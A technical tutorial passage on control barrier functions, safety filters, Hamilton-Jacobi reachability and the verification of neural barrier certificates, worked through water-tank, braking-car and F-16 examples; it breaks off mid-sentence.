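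Controller B violates the condition at the boundary. When the level is 1.2, so that h = 0, the worst next level is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3 and h becomes −0.1. Changing γ doesn't help, because at the boundary the condition requires h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 0 for every γ. Lowering B's target from 1 to 0.8 fixes this. The worst case is then h(x_{k+1}) = 0.5h(x_k), which satisfies the condition with equality when γ = 0.5.

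A failed test shows only that this h does not prove safety; another function might still prove it. B, however, is unsafe, as its reachable sets showed.

### Filtering a learned controller

The inequality can do more than test a finished controller. Suppose a neural network π proposes the input π(x). A safety filter checks the proposal and replaces it, if necessary, with the closest input that satisfies the CBF inequality:

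minimise ½|u − π(x)|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

At a given state, everything in the constraint except u is a known number or vector, so the constraint is linear in u. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard software solves small ones in real time.

For one constraint and no input limits, a formula replaces the software. Collect the terms into a = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = −α(h(x)) − ∇h(x)·f(x), so that the constraint reads a·u ≥ b. If the proposal satisfies it, the filter passes the proposal on. Otherwise the closest allowed input lies on the plane a·u = b, and the shortest way there runs along a. Setting u = π(x) + λa and solving a·u = b gives λ = (b − a·π(x))/|a|². Both cases fit in one line:

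u = π(x) + max(0, b − a·π(x)) a/|a|²

If a is zero, the input has no immediate effect on h. The definition of a CBF then ensures that b is not positive, so the proposal already satisfies the constraint.

The formula uses only the network's output, so there is no need to propagate sets through thousands of ReLU neurons, and the same filter works for a larger network or a human operator. The proof covers the network and the filter together, so the network may still be unsafe on its own.

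The tank follows x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, and the worst-case condition becomes u ≤ γ(1.2 − x) − 0.2. Placing this filter behind controller B gives the following results.

| γ | Largest input allowed | Effect on B | Resting level without disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 − 0.9x | No change below a level of 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5x | Every command is smaller by 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 − 0.2x | At level 0, the command drops from 0.5 to 0.04 | 0.2 |

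All three versions prevent overflow. With γ = 0.5, the filter turns B into the repaired version with a target of 0.8. With γ = 0.2, it intervenes constantly and keeps the tank nearly empty, even though B could not cause an overflow in one step from level 0.

Enforcing several constraints at once is harder. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, note that closed formulas exist only for a few constraints, and that the solution of a quadratic program can jump as the state changes. The safety proof doesn't cover such jumps because it assumes a Lipschitz continuous controller. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions under which the quadratic program produces a Lipschitz continuous controller. Mestres and colleagues instead minimise a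 function that grows to infinity as the input approaches any constraint, and prove that the resulting controller is smooth. They train a neural network to approximate the controller's output quickly. The approximation can violate the constraints unless the network's design enforces them, in which case smoothness is no longer guaranteed.

### Braking before a wall

In the tank, the input acts directly on the quantity that must stay safe. A car is different, because its brakes change its speed, and only the speed changes its position. Let p be the position of a car and v its speed, with a wall at p = 1. The input is the acceleration u, which cannot exceed 1 in either direction:

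dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, |u| ≤ 1

The distance to the wall, h = 1 − p, is not a CBF, although it is the natural first choice. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on u, so the CBF inequality is v ≤ α(1 − p). If the car is going too fast, no input can satisfy this inequality at that moment. The set where h ≥ 0 is the constraint set, which also contains states where a crash is already unavoidable.

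A car that brakes fully from speed v stops after a time v and covers a distance of v²/2. Subtracting this stopping distance gives, for v above 0,

h = 1 − p − v²/2, with ḣ = −v − vu = −v(1 + u)

Full braking, u = −1, makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the inequality whenever h ≥ 0, so the car can always meet it within its limits. When the car is standing still or backing away, h = 1 − p suffices, and the two formulas join smoothly at v = 0.

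At p = 0.6 and v = 1, the car is still 0.4 short of the wall, but h = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Even with full braking it would not stop until p = 1.1, so it hits the wall at a speed of 0.45. The rule that a CBF steers the system back into the safe set does not help here, because it would require braking harder than the limit of 1.

With α(h) = γh, the filter limits the acceleration to u ≤ γh/v − 1. A car cruising at v = 1 must start braking at p = 0 if γ = 2, at p = 0.25 if γ = 4 and at p = 0.4 if γ = 10. As γ grows, the braking point approaches p = 0.5, the last place from which the car can stop in time.

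### High-order barrier functions and input limits

The stopping distance was easy to write down for this car. A more general recipe starts from the simple function h = 1 − p and applies the barrier idea twice. First define

h₁ = ḣ + γ₁h = γ₁(1 − p) − v

If h₁ stays non-negative, then ḣ ≥ −γ₁h, and by the earlier proof h stays non-negative too. The rate of change of h₁ does contain u, so h₁ can play the role of the barrier function. The requirement ḣ₁ ≥ −γ₂h₁ becomes

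u ≤ γ₁γ₂(1 − p) − (γ₁ + γ₂)v

This construction is a high-order CBF. For systems in which the input acts even less directly, engineers repeat the step until the input appears. In their survey, Ames and colleagues call the version with constant factors γ₁ and γ₂ an exponential CBF, and use it to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones. The guarantee requires that h and h₁ both start non-negative. Moon and colleagues stress that the guarantee therefore protects a smaller set than the original, here the set of states whose speed is at most γ₁ times the distance to the wall.

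The recipe does not account for the limit on u. The table compares the speed limit from h₁, with γ₁ = 1, to the highest speed from which the car can actually stop.

| Distance to wall | Speed limit from h₁ | Highest speed that allows a stop | Braking required at the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The high-order condition allows only half the safe speed close to the wall, but far away it allows a speed at which a crash is certain, because satisfying the condition there requires braking eight times as hard as the car can. A smaller γ₁ avoids this but lowers the speed limit at every distance. If the car never exceeds a speed of 4, then γ₁ = 0.25 never requires braking harder than 1, but it limits the car to a speed of 0.125 when it is half a unit from the wall.

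Finding a good h under input limits is the hard part of the method, and Wabersich and colleagues describe it as an open research question. One approach simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, from each state and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the way. For the car, the margin is 1 − p and its smallest value under full braking is 1 − p − v²/2, the function found by hand above. This h accounts for the input limits because the backup manoeuvre respects them. The survey by Ames and colleagues also describes a search for polynomial barrier functions, in which a program proves the required inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares. Another option is to train a neural network to serve as h.

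### A barrier function compared with the size of a set

Unlike the size of a reachable set, a valid CBF proves that a controller that satisfies its inequality will never bring the system into a specified unsafe set. The basic method requires no forward simulation, which was one reason Ames, Xu and colleagues gave for using barrier functions. It does require showing that the inequality can hold at every state in the safe set. The backup approach requires simulation, but of one trajectory at a time, not a whole set.

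A CBF does not limit how far the state can spread. For example, the tank rule u = −0.2 gives x_{k+1} = x_k − 0.2 + w_k. The level can never rise, so h = 1.2 − x never falls, and the rule passes the test for every γ. But its reachable set grows by 0.4 at each step without limit, so the rule is worse than A or B when judged by reachable-set size. In practice the tank would run dry. If that is also a failure, the engineer has to add it to the unsafe set, because the barrier function protects only against states in that set.

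The value of h is also not a probability or any other absolute measure of risk. At a level of 1, the tank has h = 0.2. The function 10h describes the same safe set and, with α(h) = γh, gives the same filter, but its value at that level is 2. In their work on forward reachability, Choi and colleagues note that the condition on the boundary is the same for every suitable h that describes a given set. Inside the set, the condition can differ. For example, replacing the car's h by e^h − 1 leaves the safe set unchanged, but with γ = 2, a car at p = 0 and v = 1 must now brake at about 0.2, whereas before it could hold its speed.

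Two states with the same h can also differ in how easily something goes wrong. A car parked at p = 0.5 and a car passing p = 0 at speed 1 both have h = 0.5. If the brakes fail for one unit of time, the parked car stays where it is and the moving car reaches the wall.

### Are safety filters too cautious, or impossible to obey?

A robot that never moves is safe but useless. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a gap they considered safe on a moderately busy highway. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of safe set. Some safe set is usually easy to find, but a small one makes the filter intervene unnecessarily.

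Wabersich and colleagues compared safety filters on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep nearly upright. For six seconds, the incoming commands alternated between full torque in one direction and the other. A CBF filter kept the pendulum within its limits and changed the torque smoothly, whereas a simple filter that switched to a safe controller at the boundary made the torque chatter. But the CBF's safe set was noticeably smaller than the largest possible one, which they approximated numerically on a grid. They also computed an ideal filter that was given all future commands in advance. It intervened for about the first two seconds and then let every command through. An ordinary filter minimizes the change at each moment, which does not necessarily minimize the total change.

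A filter's optimisation problem can also have no solution. If a car has a wall ahead and a truck close behind, one barrier function may require braking and another may forbid it, although each would be valid alone. When one of the conflicting requirements concerns performance, such as reaching a set speed, Ames, Xu and colleagues let the program violate it with a penalty while keeping the safety constraint strict. This does not help when both requirements concern safety. In that case, the filter can use a backup manoeuvre that satisfies every safety constraint at once, if one exists.

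Even when the program always has a solution, the filter can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a robot's controller always drives straight at a goal behind a long wall. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along it to the point nearest the goal and stays there, although it could have driven round the end. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns the general problem, in which the filter creates resting points that attract the system.

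Choi and colleagues, in their paper on when safety filters are safe, raise the more serious objection that a filter can keep h non-negative while state variables that h leaves out grow without bound, even if the original controller would have kept them bounded. For example, a filter might stop a cart that balances a pole from crossing a line on its left. If the pole leans left while the cart is at the line, the cart would have to move left to catch it. The filter forbids this, so the pole falls even though h stays non-negative. Choi and colleagues derive conditions under which the remaining variables stay bounded. Roughly, it must be possible to stabilise them using only pushes in the direction that the barrier constraint permits. In the example, an engineer could also account for the pole's angle when defining the unsafe set.

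Others object that anyone who gives a guarantee of this kind is claiming an impossible "absolute safety". Hsu and colleagues reply that a guarantee covers only a specified class of failures under stated conditions. For a self-driving car, the conditions might include the types of road, the weather and the time of day.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a safety filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet and tested it on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). From each state, the filter computed a safety margin by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, in a model with eight state variables. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup command, rather than solving a quadratic program, and gave the backup more weight as the margin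 shrank.

The jet completed all 14 tests. When the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, the jet stayed between the two limits, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. However, the filter began to act relatively far above the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less authority near the limits, but chose not to.

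The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter enforced these limits only by capping the command, and the real jet overshot. The cap would have been enough if the jet had responded as the model predicted, with a short lag and no overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the cap or using a more detailed model of the response.

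## Worst-case safety margins and how they relate to barrier functions

A control barrier function proves that a system can stay inside a particular safe set, but an engineer has to find the function first, and the set may be smaller than necessary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It assigns each state the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if the controller chooses the best inputs against the worst disturbances.

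### A game over the smallest margin

The method starts from a margin function ℓ, which is positive outside the unsafe set F and negative inside it. A common choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to F for points outside F and minus the distance to the nearest point outside F for points inside it. For the tank, ℓ(x) = 1.2 − x. The margin function only describes where F is, so unlike a barrier function it does not have to satisfy any further inequality.

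A trajectory is only as safe as its most dangerous moment, so its score is the smallest margin along the way. The safety value function is the score when the control input maximises it and the disturbance minimises it:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ(x_k), starting from x_0 = x

At each step, the opponent chooses the disturbance after seeing the current command, but without knowing later ones. This assumption is cautious because real wind, for example, does not depend on a drone's commands.

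Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs distinguished games of kind, which a player either wins or loses, from games of degree, which have a continuous range of outcomes. Keeping the system out of F is a game of kind. Scoring play by the smallest margin turns it into a game of degree, and optimal play in the second game is also optimal in the first.

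### Working backward in time

Let V_n be the value with n steps left. With no steps left, V_0(x) = ℓ(x). Otherwise the smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one from the next step on. The input cannot change the present margin, so

V_n(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over w, of V_{n−1}(f(x, u, w)) }

For a fixed controller, u is π(x), so the recursion has no maximum over u. Under controller B of the tank, the worst disturbance is always 0.2, so the next level is 0.5x + 0.7. One step of the recursion gives V_1(x) = min{1.2 − x, 0.5 − 0.5x}, which is 0.5 at x = 0. Two more steps lower the value at x = 0 to 0.15 and then to −0.025. The negative value means the tank can overflow within three steps under B, which agrees with the reachable-set result. As the horizon grows, the value at x = 0 converges to −0.2 for B and 0.2 for A.

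The limits for all starting levels are

- Controller A: V(x) = min{0.2, 1.2 − x}
- Controller B: V(x) = min{−0.2, 1.2 − x}

B's value is negative everywhere, so no starting level is safe under B. A's value is the barrier certificate from the previous section in another form, since max(x, 1) − 1.1 equals 0.1 − V(x). The recursion gives a routine way to calculate this certificate, which looked like a lucky guess in that section.

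In continuous time, the same argument over a very short step leads to a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w, of ∇V·f(x, u, w) }

with V = ℓ at the final time. At least one of the two terms must be zero, and neither can be negative. If V is smaller than ℓ, the most dangerous moment is still to come. The second term is then zero, so V stays constant under optimal play. If V equals ℓ, the most dangerous moment is now, and the best input must at least prevent V from falling.

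The car braking before a wall shows both cases. With ℓ = 1 − p and an unlimited horizon, the value V is the barrier function derived from the stopping distance. While the car approaches the wall, V is below ℓ and full braking keeps V constant. When the car is standing still or backing away, V equals ℓ.

Most value functions are not smooth everywhere. A car heading straight for a post can pass it on either side, and its value V is the better of the two options' values. The graph of V has a crease where the two are equal, so V has no gradient there. Mathematicians therefore use viscosity solutions, which replace the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions that touch V at the crease.

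### The viability kernel

With an infinite horizon, the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, also called the viability kernel. In the recursion, V(x) is never larger than the second term in the minimum, so every state has an input that makes the next state's value at least as high under any disturbance. A system that starts with V ≥ 0 can therefore keep V ≥ 0 forever. From a state with V < 0, the disturbance can force the system into F whatever the control, so no safe set can contain that state.

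The same argument works for any level above zero. Wabersich and colleagues use this to leave room for numerical error. They keep only the states where V is at least some small ε, and these states still form a control invariant set.

Suppose the tank's pump can raise or lower the level by at most 0.2 per step. It can then cancel the worst disturbance, so every level up to the overflow mark is in the kernel. From x = 0 the best achievable margin is 1.2, compared with 0.2 under A and −0.2 under B. If the pump can change the level by only 0.1 per step, the worst disturbance still raises it by 0.1 per step. Every start up to 0.7 is then safe over five steps, but over an unlimited horizon the kernel is empty, meaning that no controller can keep the tank safe from any start.

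The value function also yields a safety filter. The filter lets a learned controller's command through if V will be non-negative at the next step under the worst disturbance, and otherwise applies the input that maximises V. No filter with the same guarantee can intervene less often. But this filter can make the input chatter, as the switching filter did in the pendulum test.

### What the number measures

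The values of 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B rank the two controllers correctly, whereas the width of the reachable set did not. The values are also in the same units as the water level, so an engineer can read them as distances from the overflow mark.

A negative value is harder to interpret when the failure is a collision. For the car that was too close to the wall to stop, the value of −0.1 only measures how far it would overshoot if the wall were not there. The damage depends on the impact speed, which this margin function leaves out. The choice of ℓ also affects the size of the values, but not their sign. For example, doubling ℓ doubles every value but leaves the kernel unchanged.

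The unlimited-horizon value also does not show how soon or how likely trouble is. Under A it is 0.2 for every level up to 1, although getting near the mark from −5 takes many steps. The finite-horizon values V_n show how soon trouble can come, but not how likely it is. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, list this worst-case focus as a weakness of the method because it can lead to excessively cautious control. Treating every other car on a road as an adversary is an extreme example.

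### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

Standard software stores V at the points of a grid over the state space and updates every point at every time step. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for their pendulum, which has two state variables, and a horizon of 2.5 seconds. The calculation took about a minute on a laptop.

Each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, a system with six variables needs 10^12 values, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. A rigid drone has twelve state variables and would need 10^24 values. Hsu et al. and Ganai et al. both put the practical limit at six dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, but without the guarantee.

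Some systems can be split into smaller ones that software solves separately, but combining the results can introduce errors. Suppose a point can move at speed 1 in any direction and has one second to get away from two walls that meet at a right angle. It could move 1 farther from either wall if that wall were the only one. But if it starts equally far from both, its best move is diagonal, which adds only 0.71 to each distance. Combining the separate results therefore overstates the margin by 0.29, because the point can't move directly away from both walls at full speed at once.

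*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues) describes how to find and repair such errors, known as leaking corners. The method flags states where the subsystems' values differ by less than a threshold, and recomputes V in the full state space only at those states and at neighbouring states that the correction affects. In the example, the threshold is 1, because a point that is at least 1 nearer to one wall than to the other can move away from the nearer one. In tests with two and six state variables, the repaired values matched those of the full calculation. The computation needed for a full grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

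### Two methods side by side

Li (2021), in *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis*, compared the two approaches when researchers still mostly treated them as alternatives. Reachability needed little design effort and handled disturbances, but Li put its limit at four or five state variables and its computing time at seconds to hours. Barrier functions took milliseconds to apply and suited larger systems, but they were hard to find, and several constraints could conflict. Reachability also handled several obstacles more easily, since one margin function can cover them all.

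Li tested reachability and the classical CBF method on a Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car started about nine units from its goal, with a round obstacle of radius 2 in between. Both methods brought it to the goal without a collision. This is weak evidence for choosing between them, because Li tested only one route and the car's turning radius of 1/3 made the obstacle easy to avoid. Li also left out disturbances because the classical CBF method does not account for them, so the test did not cover reachability's main advantage.

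The strengths complement each other, which suggests computing V first and then using it as a barrier function. This works if V is smooth, because inside the kernel the best input can always keep V from falling, and the CBF inequality is weaker, since it lets V fall at a limited rate. The resulting filter acts gradually and protects the largest possible set.

However, V is often not differentiable at some points, and with an unlimited horizon it may be discontinuous. The equation for the unlimited horizon also has many solutions. If ℓ is bounded, any constant below its minimum satisfies the equation, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Such a solution is negative everywhere, which would wrongly imply that no state is safe. Researchers therefore redefined V to weight margins differently at different times.

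### Discounting the future, or the opposite

The usual remedy for an unlimited horizon is to multiply the margin at time t by a discount e^{−λt}, which makes the solution unique. Choi and colleagues explain in their work on forward reachability that the discount also removes the information a barrier function needs. From a safe state, the system can keep its margins non-negative, and the discount shrinks them towards zero, so their infimum is zero. V is therefore zero throughout the kernel. Because V has no slope there, a filter cannot use it to determine which inputs bring the system closer to danger.

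Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, used the opposite weight, e^{γt}, which grows with time. Their control barrier-value function (CBVF) satisfies a variational inequality with an additional term, γV, which turns the condition on V into the CBF inequality. The value equals the current margin if the controller can keep the margin from falling faster than e^{−γt}, because the growing weight offsets the fall. Otherwise, the value is lower. For any γ, the CBVF over a finite horizon is non-negative exactly on the states from which the system can stay safe for that long.

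The tank example illustrates all three versions. Under A the worst-case margin after k steps is 0.2 + 0.8^k, and under B it is −0.2 + 1.4 × 0.5^k. The table shows the smallest weighted margin from x = 0 over an unlimited horizon.

| Weight on the margin after k steps | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shrinking: 0.8^k | 0 | −0.05 |
| Growing: 1/0.8^k | 1.2 | −∞ |

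The shrinking weight still separates A from B but reduces A's margin to zero. With the growing weight, A's value is its present margin of 1.2, because A satisfies the discrete barrier condition with γ = 0.2. B's value is minus infinity, because its margin settles at a negative number and the weight grows without limit. The value may therefore jump from zero to minus infinity at the edge of the safe set. Choi and colleagues' 2021 definition avoids this by using a finite horizon, but a barrier function should hold for all time.

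### The inevitable forward tube

In their later paper, Choi and colleagues solve this problem by looking back from the present state instead of forward. The forward reachable tube used so far contains every state the system can reach from a starting set C. Their inevitable tube contains only the states that the system cannot reach without having passed through C. If there are disturbances, they are chosen to enlarge the tube, and the control input is chosen to keep it small.

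Suppose a boat can travel at up to 1 km/h relative to the water, and let C be the stretch of river within 1 km of a bridge. In still water, a boat 2 km below the bridge may have come from further down and never have been in C, so the inevitable tube is just C, whereas the usual tube is the whole river. If the river flows at 2 km/h, every boat below the bridge has drifted through C, so the inevitable tube includes everything downstream. A boat can stay in C forever in still water but not in this current, so the smallest control invariant set that contains C also includes everything downstream.

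To turn the tube into a value function, let h_C be positive inside C and negative outside. For each possible past of the present state, take the largest value of e^{γt} h_C(x(t)) over all times t ≤ 0. Then take the past that makes this number smallest, with the opponent choosing the worst disturbances. The result is positive inside the inevitable tube and zero outside it. The weight now shrinks towards the distant past, so the value stays bounded. Choi and colleagues prove that it is the only solution of its equation, which is

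0 = min{ V(x) − h_C(x), max over u, min over w, of ∇V·f(x, u, w) + γV(x) }

The second term cannot be negative, which is exactly the CBF inequality. The inequality arises because a visit to C has less weight the further back in time it occurred. For every state, some input, traced back over a short time δ, leads to an earlier state whose value was at most e^{γδ} times the current one. Where V is smooth, the same input works forward, so V need not fall below e^{−γδ} times its current value over the next δ.

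For the boat in the current, take h_C(x) = 1 − |x|, where x is the distance below the bridge in kilometres, and γ = 1 per hour. If a boat at x ≥ 0 has always headed upstream at full power, it has drifted downstream at 1 km/h and passed the bridge x hours ago. This is the past with the smallest weight, so V(x) = e^{−x}. If the boat keeps heading upstream at full power, V falls at a rate of V per hour, the fastest the barrier inequality allows.

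Conversely, every valid CBF h with α(h) = γh, including one found by hand, is the value function of a forward reachability problem that uses h as h_C. Since h need not fall faster than e^{−γt}, there is some past trajectory along which no earlier value of h, once discounted, exceeds the present one. The forward value is therefore h inside the safe set and zero outside.

### Why the edge must be smooth

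Choi and colleagues show that a set with a smooth boundary is control invariant exactly when the inevitable tube of its interior equals that interior. By this test, the boat's stretch of river is control invariant in still water but not in the current.

Smoothness matters because the tube is computed backward in time, while invariance concerns motion forward in time. Close to a smooth edge, the set looks like one side of a straight line. A velocity that points into the set there points out of it when reversed, so an input that keeps the system inside the set forward in time also keeps it outside backward in time. This can fail at a corner, and Choi and colleagues give examples with the double integrator, which is the car from the braking example without the wall.

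Their first set is a disc of radius 4 around the origin in the plane of position and speed. It contains states close to p = 1 and v = 3.9, from which even full braking stops the car only near p = 8.5, so the disc is not control invariant. Its inevitable tube is larger but isn't invariant either. The car passes p = 7 at a speed of about 1.7 on its way to 8.5. Another car could reach the same state without ever having been in the disc, by coming from the right, turning round at p = 5.5 and accelerating, so the state is not in the inevitable tube. The tube's edge has a corner at about p = 6.25 and v = 2.1, and a car that reaches this corner has to leave the tube.

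Another of their sets is control invariant but has a notch in its edge. At the notch, an allowed velocity and its reverse can both point into the set. States in the notch can then be reachable only from the set, so they belong to its tube. This makes the tube larger than the set, so the test fails even though the set is invariant.

A set with corners can still be control invariant and have a tube no larger than its interior. One example is the lens between the curves p = −p₁ + v²/2 and p = p₁ − v²/2, for a positive constant p₁, which has two sharp tips. When Choi and colleagues replace the tips with arcs, the boundary becomes smooth and the theorem applies.

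These results give a method for designing barrier functions. An engineer chooses a set C of states that the safe set must include, though C does not have to be invariant. The engineer then looks for a smooth function W that is at least h_C and satisfies the barrier inequality where W is non-negative. Any such W is a CBF. Its safe set contains the inevitable tube of C and must fit inside the viability kernel, so the two kinds of reachability bound the safe set from below and above. Finding W is still difficult, and Choi and colleagues train a neural network to do it.

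*Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) removes the smoothness requirement by changing the definition of a barrier function. A viscosity CBF only has to be continuous, and at a crease it must satisfy the inequality in the same weak sense as a viscosity solution. The paper returns to the CBVF with its growing weight but sets negative margins to zero, so B's value in the table would be 0 instead of −∞. A viscosity CBF is then exactly a CBVF that does not change with the horizon. The paper also proves that these are the only continuous functions that guarantee the system can both stay in the set and limit how fast it approaches the edge.

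The weaker definition is useful in practice because the maximum of two viscosity CBFs is also a viscosity CBF, whereas the maximum of two smooth functions is usually not smooth. For the car heading towards a post, an engineer could combine one function for passing on the left with another for passing on the right, and the combined function would keep the car safe from every state where either one does.

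### Invariance is not smallness

Barrier functions and reachability are therefore complementary. Reachability analysis can show how large a safe set can be and, for a small system, can produce a barrier function. A barrier function takes little computation to apply at each moment. Finding a control barrier function by hand solves a reachability problem without a grid.

These results do not support using the size of the usual forward reachable set as a safety score. Mitchell had already proved that forward tubes cannot show in general whether a safe input exists. Choi and colleagues' result is consistent with this because they compare the inevitable tube with the set it started from, not with F. They test whether the set grows, regardless of its size. In still water, for example, a boat can stay within 1 km of the bridge or within 100 km of it, so both stretches pass the test.

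An invariant set can still be unsafe. For example, the set of tank levels from 0.6 to 1.4 is invariant under controller B, but some levels in it are above the overflow mark.

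## Learning a safety certificate and checking it

Computing the exact value function produces a barrier function automatically, but only for systems with up to about six state variables. Larger systems need another way to find a certificate, a function whose inequalities prove safety. Writing one by hand takes an insight, such as using the car's stopping distance. Sum-of-squares programs automate the search, but *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) notes that they generally require both the dynamics and the barrier function to be polynomials. Many researchers therefore train a neural network as the certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that networks suit this task because they can represent any continuous function,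 including valid certificates. The difficulty is checking whether the trained network is a valid certificate.

### How a nearly correct certificate fails

For the car braking before a wall, the correct barrier function at positive speeds is h = 1 − p − v²/2. Suppose training returns

ĥ = 1 − p − 0.45v²

which underestimates the stopping distance by a tenth. Even under full braking, ĥ falls at a rate of 0.1v. With γ = 2, the CBF inequality therefore fails wherever ĥ lies between 0 and 0.05v. Among positions and speeds from 0 to 1, these states form a thin strip that makes up 2.5% of the total, and the average violation over all states is only 0.0008.

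The small training loss is misleading because the strip runs along the whole edge of the supposed safe set, where the proof of invariance most needs the inequality to hold. A car at p = 0.55 and v = 1 has ĥ = 0 and so counts as safe, yet it will hit the wall at a speed of 0.32 even under maximum braking.

An error in the other direction is harmless. With 0.55 in place of 0.45, the inequality holds at every state in the safe set, and the car only brakes a little earlier than necessary. High accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a certificate to be valid.

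### Training with counterexamples

Vertovec and colleagues train their networks in a typical way. They sample states, sort them into safe and unsafe ones, and add up three kinds of penalty:

- on safe states, s(δ − h(x))
- on unsafe states, s(h(x) + δ)
- on safe states again, s(−r(x)), where r(x) = max over u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x)

Here s is a smooth version of the ReLU function, and δ is a small margin. The first two penalties push h above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones. The third enforces the CBF inequality, r(x) ≥ 0. Training starts with the first two and gradually adds the third. Vertovec and colleagues also give more weight to the unsafe samples with the highest values of h, which the network is closest to misclassifying as safe.

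The penalties conflict. A car at p = 0.6 and v = 1 has not hit the wall, so the first penalty pushes h up there. But the car can no longer stop in time, so no valid barrier function can be positive at that state. Even a perfect certificate therefore has a positive loss, and the size of the loss doesn't show whether a certificate is valid.

Fresh random samples will rarely land in a thin strip of violations, so researchers search for violations deliberately. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier looks for a state anywhere in the domain that violates the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and tries again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the loop ends with a valid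 certificate. For the car, every counterexample would come from the strip, and retraining on them would push the coefficient up from 0.45 towards 0.5. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) adapts the loop to systems without a known formula, using sampled states and the states that follow them.

A quick search for violations can come before the slower search for a proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains for control engineers, starts from a large batch of states and moves each one toward violating the inequality. If any state ends up violating it, the certificate is wrong and no proof attempt is needed. If none does, the certificate may still be wrong, just as it may be after simulation runs that find no violation. Manganaris and colleagues call this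 kind of search falsification. The whole loop of training and checking may never end, because each round of retraining can repair one violation and create another.

### Proving the inequality at every state

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can prove that a network has no violations. It decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a given formula. The engineer writes a formula that describes a violation, which is either an unsafe state with h ≥ 0 or a state with h ≥ 0 where every input breaks the CBF inequality. If no values satisfy the formula, the certificate is valid. Formulas with sines and exponentials are too hard to decide exactly, so the solver dReal uses a small tolerance. A result of no violations is still a proof, but a violation that dReal reports may be a false alarm.

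For ReLU networks, a mixed-integer program can also check the certificate. It gives each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and the solver searches the combinations. *LLM2Cert* (2026) observes that the choice of verifier depends on the form of the certificate: formulas suit SMT solvers, piecewise-linear networks suit mixed-integer programs, and researchers have turned to methods that compute bounds for neural certificates. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly, partly because they make little use of GPUs.

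Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Let F(x) be the quantity that must be positive, such as r(x). The method encloses each non-linear step of F between two straight lines or planes, as in the zonotope calculation for ReLU neurons, and works backwards from the output to the state. This gives a linear function a·x + b that lies below F everywhere in a box of states. The minimum of this function over the box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, F is positive throughout the box.

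The valid car certificate, 1 − p − 0.55v², shows the benefit of keeping track of the state. Under full braking its rate of change is −v + 1.1v, where the first term comes from the motion and the second from the braking. For speeds between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at least −1 and the second at least 0.55. Adding these separate bounds gives −0.45, which is too low for a proof. A linear bound keeps both terms as functions of v, so they combine to 0.1v, which is at least 0.05. A proof with separate bounds would require cutting this speed range into eight slices.

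When a linear bound is too loose, the tools also cut the box in half and try again on each half, where straight lines fit the curves better. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If the time limit expires with some boxes still undecided, the result is "inconclusive", neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The CBF inequality adds a complication, because it contains the gradient of the network as well as its value. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, and the tool knows each entry only within a range. Vertovec and colleagues bound these products with McCormick's inequality from 1976. If x is at least x₀ and y at least y₀, then (x − x₀)(y − y₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

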